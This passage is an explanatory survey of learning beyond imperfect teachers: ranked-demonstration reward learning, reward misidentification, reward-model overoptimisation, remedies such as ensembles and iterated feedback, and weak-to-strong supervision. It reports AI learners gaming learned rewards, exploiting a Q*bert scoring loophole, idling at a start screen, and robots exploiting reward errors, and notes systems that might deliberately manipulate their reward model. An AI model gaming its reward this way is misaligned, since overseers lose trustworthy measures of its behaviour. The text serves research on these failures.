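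### Making the ranking out of noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, generated the ranking automatically. Their method, D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), clones the advisor, then deliberately makes the clone worse by sometimes replacing its chosen action with a random one. For the Atari games, they recorded 20 runs at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100%. They assumed that more noise meant worse play, ranked the runs accordingly and passed them to T-REX.

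The runs range from random play up to the clone's level, and the learner tries to extend that improvement beyond the clone. It assigns a low reward to features that become more common as noise increases and a high reward to those that become less common.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three training runs. It scored 95 against 59 in Breakout, and 2,072 against 1,168 with a one-legged robot called Hopper. The exception was Pong, where D-REX lost by 9.5 points on average and the best demonstration won by 14. In Q*bert, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In the other six Atari games, it outscored the best demonstration by an average of 39%.

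The worst game in each set of trials matters more for safety. D-REX's worst result was better than the advisor's in six of the seven Atari games. The exception was Pong, where D-REX's worst score was −21, a total defeat, and the advisor's was −5.

Beating the advisor in some of these games takes little insight into what the advisor wanted. In an experiment reported in the paper's appendix, Brown and colleagues trained another player on a reward of 1 for every moment it stayed in the game. This player had no information about the advisor, yet it beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. D-REX scored higher still in those games and also learned Enduro and Seaquest, where the survival bonus was useless, so it had learned more than to stay alive.

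The other detail concerns inactivity. In early attempts, the learned reward function often gave the learner a small reward just for existing, so the learner sometimes stayed at the start screen and collected it indefinitely. The team fixed this by adding a few recordings of complete inactivity and ranking them last. As they acknowledge, this puts some human knowledge back into the method, and inaction may be the best choice in very risky settings. For example, a surgical robot trained this way would learn that holding still is worse than moving at random.

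### When is the learner guaranteed to do better?

The same paper gives a condition under which a learner is certain to outperform its advisor:

J(best) − J(advisor) > m + 2e / (1 − γ)

J is the true return, which in this theorem is a discounted sum without the factor (1 − γ) that Kosoy puts in front. The left side is the advisor's shortfall, or how far the average demonstration falls below the best possible policy. On the right, e is the largest error in the learned reward in any situation, and γ is the discount factor. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of bricks left, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The feature mismatch, m, is the largest difference between any feature's discounted total under the best policy and its discounted total under the learner's policy.

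The right side limits how far the learner can fall short of the best policy. At each step, errors in the learned reward can make the learner's policy look better than it is by up to e, and the best policy look worse by up to e. Over an endless task, the discounted steps add up to 1 / (1 − γ), so these errors can account for a difference of at most 2e / (1 − γ). Any further difference must come from the features and can't exceed m. If the advisor falls short of the best policy by more than 2e / (1 − γ) + m, the learner must be better than the advisor.

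With an error of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.9 and a mismatch of 0.1, the threshold is 0.1 + 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.3. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 10, so an advisor who falls short by more than 3% of that range is certain to be overtaken. At a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold rises to 0.1 + 0.02 / 0.01 = 2.1. An advisor whose only fault is one early mistake that lowers the return by 0.5 is certain to be overtaken at 0.9 but not at 0.99. An advisor who loses 0.05 at every step is certain to be overtaken at both, because that shortfall grows from 0.5 to 5. However, the mismatch is also a discounted total, so keeping it down to 0.1 is harder at 0.99.

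The theorem explains why the experiments used weak advisors, or at least why weak advisors made success likely. The worse the advisor, the more error the learned reward can contain and still meet the theorem's condition. If the advisor is already close to optimal, the learned reward must be almost perfect to meet it.

The condition is much less useful as a practical test. A learner whose feature totals nearly match those of the best policy is already close to optimal under the learned reward, so assuming a small mismatch comes close to assuming the conclusion. The mismatch term can be dropped if the learner finds the best policy for its learned reward, since no other policy can beat it on that reward. That leaves e, which nobody can measure from the demonstrations because it covers every situation, including those that no demonstration reached. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary,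 since Q*bert shows that a learner can outperform its teacher even with a poor learned reward.

Rankings help by ruling out wrong rewards. In an idealised model, Brown and colleagues show that each random comparison halves the set of candidates, so seven comparisons remove more than 99% of them. But the remaining candidates can still all be wrong about situations that no comparison included.

### Faults that noise does not resemble

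D-REX relies on performance getting worse as noise increases, which it did almost steadily in the nine tasks that Brown and colleagues tried. Others doubt that this holds more widely. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) calls D-REX's assumption an "unhelpful inductive bias", proposes measuring how performance falls with noise instead, and reports results 87.5% better than D-REX's on average in three robot tasks. In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), Chen, Paleja and Gombolay add that the harm done by noise depends on whether it comes at a critical moment. In surgery, for example, a random twitch of the instrument is harmless in open space but may be fatal next to an artery. They also point out that noisy runs cover only a narrow range of the ways to perform badly.

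Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, repeat the doubt about steadily falling performance, though they did not test D-REX against their own method. They also object to other work that treats imperfect behaviour as good behaviour plus random noise, because real people have particular weaknesses. Someone may struggle with one skill every time but be competent at everything else.

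For D-REX, a consistent weakness is worse than a random one. Suppose a surgeon always makes an unnecessary second cut. The clone makes it too, but less often as noise increases. Because D-REX treats noisier runs as worse, the learned reward will favour the second cut. T-REX could avoid this with ranked demonstrations, but only if at least one lacked the second cut and the person ranking them knew that this was an improvement.

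### Several advisors with different faults

Pan and colleagues use differences between advisors to find the good actions. Suppose one advisor acts expertly 90% of the time and another only 10%, and both supply the same number of recordings. Then nine out of ten expert actions come from the first advisor. A network trained to predict which advisor produced each action will in effect sort the actions into two groups. The groups are unlabeled, so an expert checks five examples to identify the expert group. The learner then trains on a reward for acting like that group. The team keeps updating this reward as the learner reaches new situations, whereas T-REX and D-REX keep their rewards fixed.

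The experiments used six simulated advisors on four robot tasks. In the harder version, only 5% to 15% of each advisor's actions came from a fully trained policy, and the rest came from a mediocre one. On Ant, the learner scored 5,932, compared with an average of 1,816 for the advisors' recordings and 6,766 for the fully trained policy. Across both versions, the learner beat the recordings' average in seven of eight cases but never matched the fully trained policy's score. So the method can recover the best behaviour in mixed recordings, but these experiments give no sign that it can exceed that behaviour.

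Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask whether a learner can recover the right aim when none of its advisors is close to optimal. They avoid committing to one reward at the start. For each advisor k, somebody states a limit εₖ on how far that advisor falls short of the best. The learner keeps every reward r that is consistent with this limit:

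J(best policy under r) − J(advisor k under r) ≤ εₖ

These rewards form the advisor's feasible reward set. The learner keeps only the rewards that are in every advisor's set, so adding advisors can shrink the remaining set but never enlarge it.

The paper's clearest test uses a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each of the 20 advisors knows a different shortcut and walks past the other 19, so most advisors ignore any given shortcut. A standard method that fits a single reward to the pooled recordings learns little from this, because it favours what advisors do most often. With feasible sets, one advisor's recordings can rule out a reward that the others' recordings would allow. If a candidate reward penalises the seventh shortcut, the seventh advisor looks worse than the stated limit allows, so the learner discards that reward.

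Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best route scored below the top-scoring route under the learned reward, so 0 means that no route scored higher than the best one. As the number of advisors rose from 1 to 20, this gap fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with feasible sets, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with the standard method. Each advisor knew at most one shortcut, but the reward learned from all 20 with feasible sets gave a route that used every shortcut close to the highest score.

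Another experiment applied the same idea to a small language model with five advisors. Each advisor could use one of five arithmetic tools and made errors with the other four. With all five advisors, the learned score ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The standard method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

The paper also contains a case in which a ranking method like T-REX fails even though every comparison it receives is correct. The three available actions are the best, a middling one and the worst. One advisor always takes the best action, two nearly always take the middling one, and one always takes the worst. The learner is told only that each of the first three advisors is better than the last. Two of the three comparisons favour the middling action, so if the learner has a fixed amount of reward to distribute, the best fit gives all of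 it to that action. The example depends on leaving comparisons out. If the learner were also told that the first advisor is better than the next two, the best fit would favour the best action. Brown and colleagues used a complete ranking when they ran T-REX. But people who specialise in different things can be hard to rank completely, and feasible sets don't need a ranking.

They need the limits εₖ instead. The learner throws out the true reward if a limit is too strict and keeps wrong rewards if it is too loose. Kim and colleagues' guarantee for advisors who are all far from optimal requires limits close to each advisor's actual shortfall, as well as advisors whose combined abilities cover the task. These shortfalls are often unknown in practice, so the team suggests starting with loose limits and tightening them gradually while checking the results. Even exact limits leave some useless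 rewards in the set, including one that is the same everywhere, so the learner also needs an example of clearly bad behaviour to choose against.

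## What goes wrong when a learned goal is pushed past the teacher's examples?

A learner that improves on its demonstrations usually does things that none of them contain, and nobody has checked whether the learned reward is accurate for those things. Training makes this worse, because the learner can raise its score by finding situations where the learned reward is too high.

Some errors in a learned reward only make the improvement smaller than it looks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a learned reward that equals the true reward plus random error. If the true reward and the error both follow bell curves of the same width, an action that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better than average, and the other 2 points are error. Searching harder for high-scoring actions still finds better ones. The true reward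 starts to fall only if the errors grow as the learner moves further from the teacher's examples. For instance, if longer answers were better in every example, the learned reward may keep rising with length long after extra length has stopped helping. T-REX's preference for long games of Pong was a mistake of this kind.

### Rewards that pass the test and fail in use

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) use "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that predicts the advisor's comparisons well but produces bad behaviour when a policy is trained on it. They simulated three tasks. In Reacher, a jointed arm must touch a target with its tip. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on their arm. A program that knew the true reward answered 52,326 comparisons between recordings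 without error. The recordings ranged from random movement to the behaviour of a fully trained policy, so the learner had excellent examples to learn from.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for a policy trained on the learned reward, and the second is for a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
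|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the bad policy received a higher learned reward than the good one. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimized the reward successfully, and the fault was in the reward.

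The Reacher arm folded itself up and spun. Joint speed doesn't affect the true reward, but in the recordings high speed happened to correlate slightly with high reward, so the learned reward slightly favored speed. None of the recordings contained very fast spinning, and at extreme speeds that slight preference outweighed everything else in the learned reward. Tien and colleagues call such irrelevant inputs distractor features. The arm performed better as they removed more of these features.

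Removing distractors didn't help with feeding, because the learned reward was wrong about a relevant input. In almost every recording, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so "get closer to the mouth" and "move further back" fitted the comparisons about equally well until the spoon reached the mouth. The learned reward gave higher scores for moving back, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Testing on new comparisons couldn't reveal this error because they came from the same kinds of recordings.

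Imperfect answers from the simulated advisor made misidentification worse but no easier to detect. In one condition, the advisor sometimes chose wrongly between runs of similar quality, which affected fewer than 3% of the labels. In another, it declined to compare two bad runs. Both conditions produced much worse policies than perfect answers did, yet the learned rewards predicted new comparisons at least as well. Some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

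Leaving information out of the learned reward's inputs did even more damage. Without data on where the food went, the reward trained a robot that brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, succeeding in 4% of attempts. With that data, the robot succeeded in 97% in the same set of tests. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% without any data on the food, so the robot needed the data to learn the goal but not to achieve it.

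Tien and colleagues also tested HalfCheetah, the running robot on which T-REX had done well. With 7,140 or more comparisons, the learned reward was roughly right. The true reward for HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, and a single trend is much easier to extend than the several conditions that make up a good scratch.

### When more optimisation starts to hurt

Optimising against a learned reward often helps at first and does harm only later. Gao and colleagues measured where the harm begins. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the team replaced the human advisor with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models. The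 language model had first been trained to imitate answers written by people, so any rise in its gold score means that it improved on that imitation.

The team optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. To measure how far either method had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one prompt is

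K = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting policy gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability after optimisation. A policy that always gives an answer that used to come up one time in eight has a divergence of log 8, or about 2.1. With d as the square root of the divergence, the change in true reward followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

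A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means errors in the learned reward outweigh that gain sooner. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward rises to 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5 at d = 5, then falls back to zero at d = 10. Beyond that point, the learner does worse than if it had remained a clone. The learned reward keeps rising, so it can't be used to detect the decline. These values are only an illustration. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, and the largest test used 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2.

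For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and falls to zero at d = 7.4. Divergence grows at very different rates under the two methods, so the same d doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the true reward the learner could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want, and the team warns that the curves may fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate their reward model. The basic pattern has held up, however. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimisation in reinforcement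 learning, in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and in selection among finished answers.

### How much optimisation do the comparisons support?

A learner in practice has no gold score to tell it when to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a stopping point from the number of comparisons, M. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. If the policy's divergence from its starting point is at most K, then

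gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The formula combines two limits. First, a policy that stays within divergence K of one that chooses blindly can gain at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data give no information about the rest. The learner can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, which lies only about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the average if answer quality follows a bell curve.

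The two limits are about equal when K is close to log(pM), and Aouad and colleagues recommend optimising to that point. Stopping at less divergence wastes information, while going further risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. If p is 0.01, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain from 2.3σ to 4.2σ, so 500 times the data less than doubles it. Since p is an idealised quantity that is hard to measure, the rule is more useful for adjusting a divergence budget that already works than for choosing the first one.

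The theorem predicts a plateau with no later decline. Its best case uses a learned reward that rates unfamiliar answers as average, but real reward models can rate them far too highly.

To test the rule, the team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the best true reward grew almost exactly with √(log M) (R² = 0.992). Log M fitted nearly as well (0.990), and growth in proportion to M fitted badly (0.571). The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. The team hasn't yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

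### Separating what people want from what they get wrong

A gold model has no goal apart from its scores, whereas people's behaviour reflects both their goals and their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can separate the two.

They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which stands for everything that turns goals into actions, including biases and false beliefs. The person's policy is then π = p(R). An observer sees only π, and for any reward whatsoever there is some planner that turns it into exactly that policy. Take the surgeon who always makes an unnecessary second cut. At least three explanations fit:

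- The surgeon values the second cut for its own sake and is perfectly competent.
- The surgeon wants the patient to heal quickly and wrongly believes that the cut helps.
- The surgeon wants the patient to heal slowly and is so confused that every choice works against that aim.

These explanations can predict the same actions by the surgeon in every possible operation, so more recordings don't help tell them apart. This is worse than the ordinary ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, which an observer can reduce by watching a competent person in many different environments. Whatever the agent does, its regret would be at least half of the worst possible under some reward that fits the observations.

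Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, favours the wrong explanations here. "The surgeon wants to do exactly what the surgeon does" is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour alone, while a realistic account has to spell out each bias and its strength. We also can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite, because reversing both the goal and the planner barely lengthens an explanation.

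The first part of this argument is a theorem with a one-line proof. The claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence such as disagreements between cultures about what counts as rational. An agent that adopts the simplest explanation treats its advisor as already perfect, so it has nothing to improve. To surpass the advisor, it needs an assumption about which of the advisor's actions are mistakes.

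People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on them, and Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". Jeon and colleagues' choice formula is one such assumption. It rules out the surgeon who always works against the goal, but not the one who values the second cut.

More specific assumptions about error can help with that. For example, people often give too little weight to distant benefits. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) works out how much a learner that allows for this can infer about someone's reward. But a wrong assumption can mislead the learner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from each common model before the inferred reward becomes faulty.

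Rankings also narrow the set of rewards that could explain the teacher's examples. Brown and colleagues prove that a reward can give the best policy the highest score and still score a terrible policy and a fairly good one equally. A ranking of all three policies rules out that reward. But a surgeon who believes in the second cut will also rank operations that include it above those that don't, so rankings help only to the extent that people judge better than they perform.

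Extra data helps most when someone chooses it to distinguish between explanations that all fit the existing data. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds to study this problem. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it walks and settles when it stops, so a learner can easily mistake still water for the real goal, which is to reach a certain square. Their method collects preferences about the runs likely to be most informative and sorts those runs into a complete ranking. It had the highest average return in five of six tasks, including a world with lava, where it scored 17.7 against 8.7 for standard training. With only five runs per task, they describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and the method may be sensitive to errors in the preferences it collects.

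### What the remedies cost

The usual precaution against overoptimisation is to penalise divergence from the starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early and did not increase the true reward reached at a given divergence. When Tien and colleagues tried a penalty based on an estimate of the divergence, the robot behaved worse because it could also exploit errors in the estimate.

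A penalty can also fail in principle. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a penalty works if very large errors in the learned reward are rare enough. Otherwise, a policy can earn an enormous learned reward while being no more useful than the one it started from. Suppose the starting policy gives a worthless answer once in a million times, and the learned reward overrates that answer by 1,000 points. If the policy changes to give that answer 1% of the time, the divergence rises by only about 0.08, but the average learned reward rises by 10. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured didn't appear to have such extreme errors. Where a penalty does work, it restricts good changes along with bad ones. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, doubling the largest possible gain requires four times the divergence.

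Another precaution is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles reduce overoptimisation, especially if the models differ from the earliest stage of training. They don't eliminate it, because all the models share some errors, just as a vote among advisors keeps the mistakes they all make. A cautious version uses the lowest score. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), cautious combination has substantially reduced overoptimisation in experiments, particularly with noisy labels. But if three models give a new kind of stitch 9, 8 and 2, the learner treats it as a 2, even if it is an improvement. Real improvements are often unfamiliar, so a cautious learner can miss some of them.

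Collecting fresh comparisons as the learner improves addresses the cause more directly, because the advisor then judges the new behaviour itself. If Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning started afresh after each of k rounds, the peak gain would be k times as high, so four rounds would raise the 1.36 in the earlier example to 5.4. They expected this scaling to break down at some point, and it did in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), which ran four rounds with small language models and a gold model as the advisor. The true reward improved, but the gains shrank after the third round and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

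The most reliable method tested kept all the old comparisons and restarted each round from the original policy. Restarting limits how much the learner can improve, because it discards the previous round's progress. Continuing from the latest policy keeps that progress but also keeps the policy's faults. A learner that overoptimised in the second round never recovered, and its average true reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth.

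In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues added new comparisons over 50 rounds, and the resulting policies still performed poorly. New comparisons also require an advisor who can judge behaviour that is better than the advisor's own. As with DAgger, the advisor corrects a mistake only after the agent has made it. This is more dangerous with a feeding robot, which may push a spoon into someone's face, than with a language model, which gives a bad answer.

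## Can a capable student outgrow a weaker supervisor's labels?

An advisor who is often wrong may still get many labels right. A student that already knows a lot about the subject may learn the rule behind the correct labels without picking up all of the mistakes. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a capable model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than that supervisor. This is harder to explain than the improvement a learner gets from many teachers, because there are no other teachers to outvote a single supervisor's errors.

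### A small model in the person's place

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small language model in place of the person and a large one in place of the capable system:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples. This model is the supervisor.
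2. They trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. This model is the student.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had so far only learned to predict text. Pretraining the largest had taken about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

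share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student recovers 12 of the 20 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, a share of 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels scores 1. The measure is unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. If the ceiling were 62%, a change of one percentage point in the student's accuracy would change the score by 0.5.

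The students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the margin varied widely. On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, where the task was to find the best move, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was only slightly smaller but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. Some of those students solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without any training on puzzles.

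The third task was reward modelling, in which the student predicts which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This result matters most for safety, because developers train chatbots on such learned rewards. Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the rewards and didn't train a policy on them, so overoptimisation could make the outcome even worse.

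### Letting the student disagree

Plain training pushes the student to agree with the supervisor everywhere, including where the supervisor is wrong. To counter this, the team added what they call an auxiliary confidence loss, which replaces each label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) · supervisor's label + α · student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 70% chance of being true, and the student's answer is "false". If the student's answer has a weight of α = 0.75, the largest value the team used, the training target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. This target favours "false", so training supports the student's answer over the supervisor's label. α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student learns from the labels before its own answers begin to count.

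For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made smaller students slightly worse. The formula strengthens the student's wrong answers as much as its right ones, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor. The rounding also required knowing that about half the statements in each task were true.

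No single remedy worked on every task. In chess, results improved with a chain in which each model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one. This helped little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

### Knowledge from pretraining

Burns and colleagues suggest that the supervisor only needs to show the student which of its existing skills to use. For example, a model that has read millions of reviews can already tell praise from complaint, and a few thousand flawed labels may be enough to show it that the supervisor wants this distinction.

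*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 471 copies of two open language models, saved at different points in pretraining. Each copy learned to judge chatbot answers from a smaller model's labels. The earliest copies failed to beat their supervisor, but later ones succeeded, and accuracy then levelled off with further pretraining. The successful copies tended to be those in which a simple linear rule could already extract the right answer from the model's internal activity.

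Their theory represents a task as one direction in a space with very many dimensions. A student that starts at random is almost perpendicular to that direction. They prove that on hard enough tasks, such a student learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. Pretraining helps by starting the student close to the right direction. This explanation gives the student a large advantage over its supervisor and assumes that the main pattern in the pretraining data is relevant to the task.

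*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes less prior knowledge. That knowledge only narrows the right direction down to a small part of the space, and the student uses the supervisor's labels to find the direction within that part. But the supervisor must already be good at the task, and its error limits the guaranteed accuracy.

Pretraining may have helped the student too much in the 2023 experiment, since it had probably read similar questions with people's answers. Burns and colleagues therefore tested image models that had never seen a category label as students. The supervisor, an old network called AlexNet, classified 56.6% of photographs correctly. The best student reached 64.2%, closing 42% of the gap between the supervisor and the 74.9% ceiling. So the student doesn't need to have seen labelled answers before, but it does need a good internal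 description of the images.

### Errors the student cannot copy

A student might also surpass its supervisor because it fails to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. In the 2023 experiments, larger students agreed with those mistakes less often than smaller students did, although all were trained to match the labels.

To test how much this matters, Burns and colleagues made sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. Students became far more accurate than their labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on them when the errors came from a supervisor that used a subset of the students' own features and so was easy to imitate. In the most extreme version, they added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's label. The average share recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss.

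Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a simple case. Their student is linear, and it keeps whatever part of the labels it can represent and drops the rest. Its average squared error is then

student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

where A is the error the student would make even with correct labels. Suppose A is 0.5. One supervisor has an error of 3, all of which the student can represent, and another has an error of 5, of which the student can represent only 1. The first supervisor is more accurate, but its student ends up with an error of 3.5, while the other's student ends up with 1.5. The best supervisor for a student is therefore not always the most accurate one.

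Li and Cai tested this only on artificial data. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports something similar in real language models that learned mathematics from better models. It compared two teachers for the same student, and the clearly more accurate teacher produced a much weaker student than the other teacher, which shared the student's origin.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) seems to conflict with this result, since it found that weak-to-strong gains depend on the supervisor and student knowing different things. The two results may be compatible. A student with a better teacher has to absorb as much as possible, which is presumably easier if the two models are alike, while a student with a worse teacher benefits from not sharing the teacher's mistakes. The paper also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable,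 which would make one AI system less useful as a supervisor for another.

### Stopping before the student becomes a clone

A student that trains for long enough on enough labels will fit the supervisor's errors too. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's accuracy rise and then fall during its first pass through the examples. Stopping at the best point would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 in reward modelling, but finding that point required correct labels. Using the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop gained only about 5 of the 15 points on the language tasks.

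*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses why stopping training early helps. The student is a very wide network, and its teacher is a narrower one that makes errors only because it is too small. The student learns broad patterns quickly and fine detail slowly. If the truth is a broad pattern and the teacher's errors are mostly fine detail, then for a period during training the student has learned the truth but few of the errors.

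The student's error can at best be the square of the teacher's, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. If the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's could fall to 0.01, but it returns to 0.1 if training isn't stopped early. If the truth has both broad and fine parts, the best time to stop for one can be wrong for the other, so the gain may be smaller.

Limiting the number of labels can have the same effect as stopping training early. In the simplest model in Zeinalpour and Najafi's *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student is the same size as the teacher, uses the same training method and trains until it fits its labels exactly. It can still beat the teacher if the number of labels is in an intermediate range, where it can lose more of the teacher's noise than of the useful signal. The student learns too little from fewer labels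 and copies the noise if it has more. Whether such a range exists, and how wide it is, depends on the noise and on how unevenly the variation in the data is spread across directions.

This result is for linear models, but Zeinalpour and Najafi cite large experiments on language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which the student eventually lost its lead over the teacher as it trained on more teacher-labelled examples. This kind of student has no knowledge of its own, so it can surpass its teacher only by discarding some of the teacher's errors.

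### The supervisor's consistent mistakes

In the theory of Yao and colleagues, the guaranteed limit on the student's squared distance from the right answer approaches the following value as training continues:

7δG / μ + 2φ² / μ²

The first term comes from noise in training, where δ sets the step size and G sets the size of the random fluctuations. Smaller steps reduce this term. In the second term, φ measures the supervisor's systematic bias, or how far its labels push the student in a wrong direction on average, and μ measures how strongly the task itself draws the student towards the right answer. More labels from the same supervisor don't reduce φ, but halving φ would cut the second term to a quarter.

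The formula is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that a student can never do better. In simulations, well-prepared students quickly overtook the supervisor, levelled off, then slowly drifted back towards its level if training continued.

Human errors are often consistent. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) attributes errors under weak supervision mainly to faulty reasoning and social bias, and less to chance. Suppose the surgeon who wrongly believes a second cut is necessary marks every operation without one as incomplete. A capable student can learn this mistake from a handful of labels because it follows a simple rule.

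One remedy is to remove bad labels before training. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident in, which helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a separate network that uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict which labels are reliable. Training that network requires a small set of correct labels.

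The labels that filtering removes tend to belong to the hardest questions. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that students trained on filtered labels can do poorly on hard questions. Its method improves the questions as well as the labels, and in some mathematics tests it recovered the whole performance gap.

### People as the weak supervisors

Using small models in place of people may make the problem look easier than it is. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they are probably much better at predicting human mistakes than a smaller model's. A student trained on human labels could then reach a low training error by learning what a person would say, right or wrong. If it imitated people perfectly, it might improve on them as little as the student improved on its supervisor in the test where every question stated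 the supervisor's verdict.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a small test on a task that language models do better than humans. Five people labelled examples and were right 60% of the time. A model given their labels as examples scored well below the 80% it reached with correct labels. The same model also reached 80% with no human labels, by searching for a set of answers that were consistent with each other and that it could predict from one another.

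Without human labels, the method did no better than guessing when the researchers tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, because the sun wasn't part of the model's idea of a good poem. A student can find the truth without labels if truth stands out to it, but it can't learn this way what a particular advisor happens to want.

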